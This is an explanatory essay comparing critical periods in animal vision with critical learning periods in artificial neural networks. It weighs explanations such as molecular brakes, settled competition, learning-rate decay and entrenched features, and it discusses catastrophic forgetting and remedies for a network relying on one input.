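A kitten whose eye reopens too late stays nearly blind in that eye, and a network that gets sharp images too late can stay inaccurate. A loss of plasticity, meaning here the capacity of synapses or weights to change, could explain both failures, but late correction can also fail in a system that changes as easily as ever. Five explanations each fit some of the cases, and they predict different results for the same treatments.

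Perineuronal nets and other regulated molecular brakes make the mature cortex resist change, and removing one of them lets ocular dominance shift again in adult rodents. This explanation has the best evidence in animals.

A deprived pathway can stay weak without any loss of plasticity if the competition is already settled. In the two-pathway model of *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, the good pathway ends up supplying nearly all of the output, and the error falls to zero. Raising the learning rate then does nothing, because each weight update is the learning rate times the gradient, which is zero. Silencing the good input should work much better. Suppose the good pathway has a strength of 9.99, the deprived one 0.012, and the target is 10. While the good input is blank, its pathway produces no output and its weights don't change, so the deprived pathway grows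 to 10. When the good input returns, the total is about 20, and both pathways shrink to about 5, where they stay because the error is zero again.

This follows from the model's equations, but Kleinman and colleagues did not test it on their split-image networks. In mice and cats, silencing the good eye brought lasting recovery. But silencing the weak eye also worked in mice, which the model cannot explain, because blanking the weak input would barely change the balance.

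The best-supported explanation for why networks first trained on blurred pictures don't fully recover is that their learning rate has fallen too low, because raising it removes nearly all of the shortfall in performance. But a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because recovery also depends on the type of deficit. Achille and colleagues used the same falling rate for several deficits, so the learning steps during recovery were equally small, yet the networks recovered quickly from upside-down pictures, less well from noise and worst from blur.

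Entrenched early features explain that ranking better. A network trained on blurred pictures develops smooth filters, and its later layers come to depend on them, whereas upside-down pictures require much the same filters as ordinary ones. Early wiring can persist in brains too. Knudsen describes barn owls that learned an unusual map of auditory space when young and could return to it as adults, when much of the extra wiring remained. Knudsen suggested that adhesion molecules lock strong synapses in place, but in 2004 this was only a hypothesis.

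Damaged units are those that training can barely change. A dormant unit has a slope of zero, and a saturated unit has a slope close to zero. In many older networks, a unit's output *o* lies between 0 and 1, and training multiplies the unit's error by *o* · (1 − *o*). That factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so training hardly changes a unit whose output is near the wrong extreme. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, discuss a simple remedy, adding 0.1 to the factor. In their simulations of word learning, this removed the advantage that the words a network learned first otherwise kept. An earlier study had found that the advantage survived the same remedy, and they suspect that the two studies' training sets differed too much to compare.

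In the table, "untested" means that none of the critical-period experiments on networks tried the treatment.

| Why late correction fails | Raise the learning rate | Silence the strong input | Delay all input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated brakes | Helps, if lifting a brake is the equivalent; found in adult rodents | No lasting recovery while the brakes stay on; mice and cats recovered anyway | Postpones closure if vision helps to apply the brakes; found in dark-reared cats |
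| Competition already settled | No help once the error is zero; untested | Lasting recovery; found in mice and cats, untested in networks | Postpones the race; fits dark-reared cats, untested in networks |
| Step size too small | Helps; found after blur | Little help; untested | Harmful only if the rate keeps falling during the delay; untested |
| Entrenched early features | Helps if the steps are large enough to overwrite them; fits recovery after blur | Better use of coarse features, little gain in fine detail; untested | No harm, since no wrong features form; noise, a rough test, did less harm than blur |
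| Damaged units | No help where the slope is zero; fits the decline in accuracy despite repeated resets | No help where the slope is zero; untested | No damage before training starts; untested |

The recovery of mice and cats is evidence against brakes on plasticity as a complete explanation, but it isn't decisive, because silencing an eye may itself loosen a brake by reducing inhibition. The most useful missing experiment would take a split-image network whose units don't respond to the right half of the image, blank the left half for some epochs, restore it, and check whether the units respond to both halves again. If they did so at an unchanged low learning rate, competition would explain the earlier failure better than the low learning rate would.

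### Childhood as a high learning rate

In Astral Codex Ten's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, Scott Alexander applies the step-size explanation to people. When his cousin was very young, he bit into a cherry tomato that burst in his mouth, and he still refuses tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander compares a network's falling learning rate to a search for the summit of Everest. Jumps of 500 miles help the climber find the Himalayas but would overshoot the summit once he is close to it. Children may have a high learning rate for the same reason. One bad tomato would then change a child a great deal, and the adult's smaller updates could not undo the change.

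This idea is appealing because a single assumption, a falling learning rate, explains both why early events have large effects and why those effects last. If the learning rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, canceling one early experience takes a hundred equal and opposite later ones. The idea also fits the recovery of the networks trained on blurred images.

A high learning rate also makes early experience easy to overwrite. Suppose a belief moves a fraction *η* of the way towards each new experience, and *η* starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 3% each time. After a long run, the first experience accounts for about 0.4% of the final belief, the fortieth for 1.1% and the hundredth for 0.4%. The influence peaks when *η* has dropped to about 3%, equal to its rate of decline. A falling rate alone therefore favours experiences from some way into childhood over the very first ones. To explain the tomato,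 Alexander also needs the "trapped prior", a belief so strong that it affects how all later evidence about it is interpreted. Even that doesn't explain why some events have a lasting effect and others don't. As a child, Alexander was once afraid of drowning at a beach, but now likes beaches as much as anyone.

Alexander's post calls learning rate decay a general principle that different systems implement in different ways, on different timescales and with different severity. That description is too simple for the visual cortex.

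Plasticity varies too much between circuits for a single learning rate to describe it. Knudsen notes that experience contributes almost nothing to the wiring of parts of the retina and spinal cord, while parts of the hippocampus, cerebellum and amygdala stay highly plastic for life. Some songbirds memorise songs only when young, while closely related species do so throughout life. In a cat's V1, neurons' preferred direction of movement becomes fixed while their preferred eye can still change. An engineer could give each layer of a network its own learning-rate schedule, but assigning a separate schedule to every circuit would only describe these differences without explaining them.

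The critical period also has to open, whereas a decaying learning rate is highest at the start. A mouse's visual cortex becomes most vulnerable about two weeks after its eyes open, once inhibition has grown strong enough. Many engineers raise the learning rate over the first few thousand steps, which gives a similar rise and fall. But that rise ends after a set number of steps, while mice that lack the enzyme GAD65 don't enter the critical period until a drug strengthens inhibition, even if they receive it as adults. The same drug later helps to close the period, so inhibition does not simply turn plasticity up or down.

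Recovery after silencing the good eye is also hard to explain by a lower learning rate. If an adult's learning rate had simply fallen, any treatment that supplies the right experience should produce slow improvement. Reverse suture supplies plenty of that experience, but it brought no lasting benefit at ages when silencing the good eye brought lasting recovery.

Plasticity also depends on the animal's state. Knudsen describes songbirds that were too old to learn songs from a tape recorder but still learned them from live birds that interacted with them. If these birds have a learning rate, it depends on attention and arousal as well as age.

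### During the closure and after it

A late deficit may cause no lasting harm either because it changes nothing or because later experience reverses the change. Adult cats and trained networks differ in which explanation applies, but curves of final performance don't show this difference.

An adult cat's visual cortex changes little when one eye is shut for three months, but a trained network changes with further training. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) started with VGG-16, a network already trained on the mostly sharp photographs of ImageNet. They trained copies of it for three more epochs, at learning rates of 0.001 and then 0.0001, and measured how often the correct category was among the top five predictions.

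| Pictures in the three extra epochs | Accuracy on sharp pictures | Accuracy on heavily blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.88% | 60.97% |
| Heavily blurred only | 16.10% | 88.43% |
| Sharp and heavily blurred | 91.03% | 87.88% |

Three epochs of training on only blurred pictures ruined the network's performance on sharp pictures, which it had previously handled well. Including sharp pictures in the training prevented this, so the harm came from their absence and not from the blur.

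The critical-period studies by Achille and colleagues and by Kleinman and colleagues could not have detected such a collapse, because they measured the harm only after long retraining on sharp pictures. Their results show that networks recover from late blur, but not that late blur leaves them unchanged. Any change may have been milder than in VGG-16, since the learning rate was very low by then. Testing the networks on sharp pictures as soon as the blur ended would show how much they had changed. It would also be a closer match to recording from a cat whose eye has just been reopened. The match would be closer still if the networks had two inputs and only one were blurred, because the cat had a normal eye open throughout.

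In the linear model, a late deficit changes almost nothing because the experimenters froze the deprived pathway, whereas an adult cortex is stable on its own.

### Catastrophic forgetting and how to prevent it

VGG-16's collapse is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of an old skill when a network trains on something new. It happens because the loss function measures errors only on the current data. If a weight of 1 suits sharp pictures and a weight of 3 suits blurred ones, training only on blurred pictures moves the weight to 3, because nothing in the loss function keeps it near 1.

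The end of the critical period protects the adult cat's balance between the eyes from this kind of loss. An ordinary network has only the weak protection of its low learning rate. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a target loss. Models that learned Spanish with a lower learning rate forgot less English but needed proportionally more steps. Below a certain rate, lowering it further didn't help.

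Weight-protection methods limit changes to the weights that matter for the old task. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that made language models keep part of their first language and learn the second badly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues modelled it on experiments in mice (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2016). When a mouse learns a new skill, some of the spines that carry synapses grow, and they stay enlarged for months while the animal learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

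Suppose the loss on the new task is ½(*w* − 3)² and the old task left the weight at 1. The penalty adds ½*λF*(*w* − 1)², where *F* is the weight's Fisher information and *λ* is the strength of protection. The weight then settles at

*w* = (3 + *λF*) / (1 + *λF*)

The weight stops at 1.2, close to its old value, if *λF* is 9, but moves to about 2.8 if *λF* is 0.1. The penalty has to differ between weights. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that an equal penalty on every weight would prevent the network from learning the second task.

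Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by training a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Ordinary training erased the earlier tasks, and a penalty applied equally to all connections left too little freedom to learn the later ones. The selective penalty preserved the old tasks and still let the network learn new ones. In a harder test with ten Atari games in random order, an unprotected network never learned to play more than one, while a protected network learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiment in a paper with the same title and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

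The penalty makes a network more like an adult cat, but only partly. It depends on what the network has learned, so it protects nothing in an untrained network. Diazepam, however, can close a mouse's critical period before the animal has learned anything from sight.

Other methods leave the weights free to change and preserve the network's behavior instead. Marek and colleagues trained a small language model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. With each new task, the model lost the ability to do the earlier ones. When they had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the old tasks and mixed these into the training, the forgetting disappeared. The same method prevented almost all forgetting in a model with a billion weights that was learning Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Networks therefore forget by default, but the forgetting can be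 prevented.

Even this method failed when a model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues estimate a language model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After they trained such a model on 100 billion tokens of text, it could learn Spanish only by losing English. Longer training thus makes a small model easier to disrupt, whereas a cat's cortex becomes harder to disrupt with age.

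### Epochs and weeks

A network's critical period advances only with training. An engineer can save the weights at epoch 30 and resume training ten years later without changing how much of the critical period remains. In a kitten, age and experience both help to set the timing. Darkness delays the end of the critical period, but Knudsen notes that even complete deprivation cannot postpone the end of a sensitive period indefinitely, because development continues without the missing experience.

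Epochs of training also don't correspond to a fixed number of weeks of development. One simulation in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* ran for a million epochs. A deficit of five epochs near the start had a lasting effect, while one of 10,000 epochs that began at epoch 500,000 had almost none. In the matrix-completion experiments, networks that started with smaller weights could train on the wrong table for longer before this caused lasting harm. The experimenter chooses both the scale of the starting weights and the length of training. "Permanent" damage in a network therefore means damage that remained at the end of the chosen training schedule. Biologists also choose when to stop an experiment, but they can't choose how long a normal kitten takes to mature.

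### The case for a shared principle

Researchers who think the two systems share a principle can accept most of these differences. Achille and colleagues write that they do not intend networks as valid models of the brain. They suggest that the brain's mechanisms may have evolved in response to constraints on information processing that apply to any learner. If so, finding a molecule that shifts the critical period would not refute the principle.

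*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* reports that early deficits have lasting effects even in networks with a constant learning rate and no units that can stop responding. It rules out those two explanations and concludes that critical periods depend mainly on network depth and the structure of the data, and that they may be fundamental to learning in deep systems.

In networks, late correction can fail without a loss of plasticity, so its failure in an animal is not enough to prove that the animal's synapses have become rigid.

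Evidence that depth and training data set the timing of the critical period in artificial networks doesn't show that they set it in animals. If they did, the critical period should stay the same as long as both stayed the same. But dissolving the material around cells in an adult rat's visual cortex makes the cortex vulnerable to monocular deprivation again, without altering its layers or what the rat has seen.

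The evolutionary suggestion is harder to test, but a version of it is plausible. Mermillod and colleagues treat forgetting and entrenchment as opposite ends of one continuum. In their simulations, networks forgot much less once their early weights had become entrenched, so the change that obstructed late learning also protected what the networks had learned first. Any system that stores old and new knowledge in the same connections has to manage this conflict between learning and retention. Resisting change is one way to manage it, but Marek and colleagues show that a network with spare capacity can instead keep learning at a high rate if it also rehearses what it learned earlier.

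## Where the comparison misleads about redundancy

A child with amblyopia loses much less than half of normal sight, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. This is one form of redundancy, shared information, in which either input would lead to the same answer. A system can also have spare capacity, meaning more units or connections than its task needs, or spare copies that can replace the whole system. Nobody can give a person a second visual cortex, but an artificial network can have all three forms of redundancy, so ignoring one input may impair it more or less than it would impair a person.

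### What the good eye hides

Kleinman and colleagues point out that people with amblyopia can do as well as anyone else on most tasks, because one eye supplies enough information. The exceptions are tasks that need both eyes at once, such as seeing depth in a random-dot stereogram. A stereogram of this kind is a pair of pictures that each look like random speckle, with one patch of dots shifted slightly sideways in one of them. The patch is not visible in either picture alone, but a viewer who sees one picture with each eye and combines them sees the patch at a different depth from its surroundings.

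Cang and colleagues list disrupted stereoscopic vision among the permanent effects of long deprivation that is not corrected in time. This loss is easy to miss in daily life because people can also judge distance with one eye, using the size and overlap of objects.

Estimates of how much an impaired eye affects everyday life are uncertain. One method is to ask people how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. *The cost-effectiveness of different visual acuity screening strategies in three European countries* cites a 3.7% loss in quality of life for people aged 35 to 40 with one impaired eye, and an 8% loss for elderly people with two. The modellers thought 3.7% was too high compared with 8%, so they assumed 1%. The choice matters because an earlier review, cited in *Patient-reported utilities in bilateral visual impairment from amblyopia and age-related macular degeneration*,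 concluded that the case for screening children depends mainly on this figure.

The harm is greater if the good eye fails. Rahi and colleagues (2002), in *Risk, causes, and outcomes of visual impairment after loss of vision*, looked across the UK for people with amblyopia in one eye who had newly lost vision in the other. In two years they found 370, of whom 86 were severely impaired or blind. Only 36 of the 102 who had been in paid work could continue. Rahi and colleagues estimated that a person with amblyopia has a lifetime risk of at least 1.2% of such a loss.

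A Dutch estimate is much higher. Van Leeuwen, Eijkemans and colleagues (2007), in *Risk of bilateral visual impairment in individuals with amblyopia*, followed 5,220 people aged 55 or over and calculated a lifetime risk of impairment in both eyes of 18% with amblyopia and 10% without. The British and Dutch researchers used the same acuity limit, so the definition of impairment explains little of the gap. The British figure is a minimum because national surveillance misses anyone whose loss goes unreported. The Dutch figure includes the ordinary eye diseases of old age, so only about 8 percentage points of it can be attributed to amblyopia. It is also based on only 192 people with the condition.

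### Removing the strong pathway

Losing the strong pathway after training is a network's equivalent of losing the good eye. An experimenter could take a split-image network trained with the right half of each image blurred early on, and freeze its weights so that the weak pathway can't start to learn. The experimenter could then replace the left pathway's output with its average over the training pictures and measure how well the network classifies from the right half alone. A network that never had a deficit should go through the same test, because it will lose some accuracy too.

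The two-pathway model in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* suggests that this test could reveal a large difference. In the earlier four-layer example, the good pathway ended with a strength of 9.99 and the deprived pathway with 0.012. A balanced network would have two pathways with a strength of 5 each. Both networks reach the target of 10, so they perform identically while their pathways are intact. Removing the good pathway would leave the deprived network with about 0.1% of the target output, whereas the balanced network would still produce half after losing either pathway.

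Kleinman and colleagues came close to this test when they masked one half of some pictures. But they did so during training, which gave the network practice at working with a single half.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, cut off inputs after training, in networks that had never had a deficit. One network learned to tell 25 hand gestures apart from two videos, an ordinary colour video and one that recorded the distance to each point. Each video had its own branch with its own output, and the branches exchanged signals along the way. After training, the experimenters replaced the signals arriving from the other branch with their average, and calculated the share of its accuracy that each branch lost:

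*u* = (*A* − *A*′) / *A*

Here *A* is the branch's accuracy with the other branch's signals and *A*′ is its accuracy without them. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without signals from the depth branch, which would take it from 80% correct to about 30%. The depth branch lost only 1% without signals from the colour branch. The network had relied almost entirely on depth. This couldn't be seen from its ordinary accuracy, because networks of this kind averaged 79.8%, slightly better than the best networks trained on a single video.

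Wu and colleagues call this greedy learning. They propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the other. To test whether this happens only when the inputs differ, they also gave networks two identical inputs. Many still relied heavily on one of them, and which one seemed to depend on chance.

A network with two equally good inputs may neglect one even without an early deficit, which is a problem for the analogy because a kitten with two normal eyes keeps many cells that respond to both. Whether a network does this probably depends on its design, since the undamaged split-image networks used both halves about equally. An experimenter who finds that a network relies mostly on one input therefore needs a control trained without a deficit before attributing the imbalance to early training.

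### What the inputs compete for

Inputs to the cortex compete for territory, as when an open eye's fibres spread through layer 4, whereas each pathway in a network keeps its own units and weights. In the linear model, the weak pathway stops learning because the strong one removes the error that both learn from, and this happens no matter how many idle units the weak pathway has.

The same thing can happen between two features of a single input. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. With the usual classification loss, each training example's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If an easy feature raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, that factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the example contributes a fiftieth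 as much to learning any other feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed this with a network of 500 hidden units that sorted points on a flat surface into two classes. When the classes overlapped slightly from left to right, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of each point. When the experimenters moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and randomly switching off units did not help. Five hundred units are plenty for two coordinates, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure.

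Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, so a network could do well by treating signs of a person's sex as clues to hair colour. The network's average accuracy was 94.6%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 40.4%. Adding a penalty on extreme output scores raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. The penalty keeps the network from becoming too confident, so some error remains to help it learn other features. The researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so it may not work as well without tuning.

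Spare capacity therefore does little to stop a network from neglecting one of its inputs, though it may have some effect. Wu and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects from front and back views, with a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. Stronger penalties left more weights near zero and made the networks rely more unevenly on the two views. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a shortage of synapses, though the two views were also still competing to reduce the error.

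The "vision laziness" that researchers at Meta and Oxford reported in multimodal models in 2026 may be another case of neglect. A removal test would help show whether those models had learned less from images or relied on them less when text was available.

### Structure is not function

The relative source variance of a network's units, like the ocular dominance of cortical cells, describes how a system is organised, not what it can do. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams raised a similar difficulty in their 2005 review, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Their best-known evidence comes from squirrel monkeys, only some of which have ocular dominance columns. According to *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2021), one animal had clear columns in part of V1 and no sign of them elsewhere.

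Older staining methods might have missed faint columns, so Li and colleagues stained the cortex for genes that switch on in recently active cells. They first removed one eye from three squirrel monkeys and injected one eye of two others to silence it. They found no columns in layer 4 of any of the five. The three monkeys that lost an eye are the better evidence, because activity had clearly dropped in the LGN layers serving that eye, while the injections had no visible effect on the LGN.

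*A simpler primate brain* reports that marmosets seem to have ocular dominance columns briefly during development and lose them by adulthood, but that closing one eye early can preserve them. Clear columns in an adult marmoset might therefore be a sign of abnormal experience.

Columns are an arrangement of cells, so their absence does not show that the preferences of individual cells are unimportant. Adams and Horton (2006) studied the two separately in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, recording from single cells in nine squirrel monkeys before checking each animal for columns. The variation in columns does show that healthy animals of one species can organise the same inputs very differently. A researcher who finds a shift in organisation in a cortex or a network still has to test what the animal or network can no longer do.

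### Connections that survive unseen

A cell that responds to only one eye may still receive signals from the other. Cang and colleagues describe recordings from monkeys in which many V1 cells that seemed to respond to only one eye changed their response, usually by firing less, when the other eye also saw something.

Some of a deprived eye's connections also survive but cannot drive cells under normal conditions. The best evidence comes from Kratz and Spear's kittens, whose deprived eye could drive many more cortical cells within hours of the normal eye's removal.

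Some people seem to have usable connections in reserve too. *Analysis of the improvement in monocular amblyopia visual acuity* describes 74 adults whose weak eye improved while disease impaired the good one. Twenty of these adults lost some of the improvement after doctors cured the good eye. Relapses were most common when the good eye had been impaired for only six to twelve months. Renewed suppression by the good eye could explain the relapses, and a longer impairment may have given the weak eye's connections time to strengthen. The study is little help in estimating how often such recovery happens, because it concerns people who had improved.

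The linear network has no such reserve. Its pathways add their outputs, so removing the strong one leaves only what the weak one was already contributing. A network with non-linear units could behave more like the kittens, because signals from one input can hold a unit below the level at which it responds to the other. Removing the strong input would distinguish these cases. If accuracy on the weak input is good immediately, the network had learned to use that input but was suppressing it. If accuracy is poor and improves only with further training, the network had either never learned to use that input or lost the ability.

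### Remedies that only networks allow

Engineers can keep a network from depending on one input by randomly leaving out inputs during training, a method called modality dropout. Wu and colleagues adapted it for their two-branch networks. At random steps, they held the signals reaching one branch at their average, so that the branch had to learn from its own input. In a guided version, they did this only when the network was learning much faster from one input than from the other. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

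| Task | Best network with one input | Two inputs, ordinary training | Random version | Guided version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, from a grey and a coloured image | 99.1% | 45.3% | 74.1% | 91.0% |
| Objects, from front and back views | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Gestures, from colour and depth video | 77.6% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 80.2% |

The digit task was designed to mislead the network. Colour was a strong clue to the digit during training but a poor one in the test, so the network did far worse with the extra input than it would have done without it. On the gesture task, the guided version's gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about two of the 482 test clips. The random version also barely changed accuracy on that task, but it made the network use the two videos much more evenly. That could be valuable if one camera later failed, a benefit that ordinary accuracy doesn't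 measure.

The nearest equivalent in animals has the opposite effect. Kittens that wore a cover over each eye in turn lost most of their binocular cells, probably because their two eyes never saw at the same time. Wu and colleagues' networks still had many training steps in which both inputs worked normally.

Input dropout does not reliably repair existing damage. Kleinman and colleagues' masked network still extracted little information from the right half of each picture after a long early blur. An engineer who notices the problem can instead restore weights saved before the damage occurred. Saved weights also make the removal test safe, whereas silencing a person's good eye puts that eye at risk.

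Wu and colleagues followed the usual practice of keeping the copy of the network with the highest accuracy on pictures held back from training. That rule can select a network that ignores one of its inputs, so an engineer who wants one input to back up another should also score each copy with each input removed in turn.

If no good copy exists, the engineer can train a new network from random weights, provided the data are still available and there is enough computing time. This removes any harm that bad early data caused, but it does not prevent greedy learning. The networks with two identical inputs also started from random weights, and many of them still came to depend on one input.
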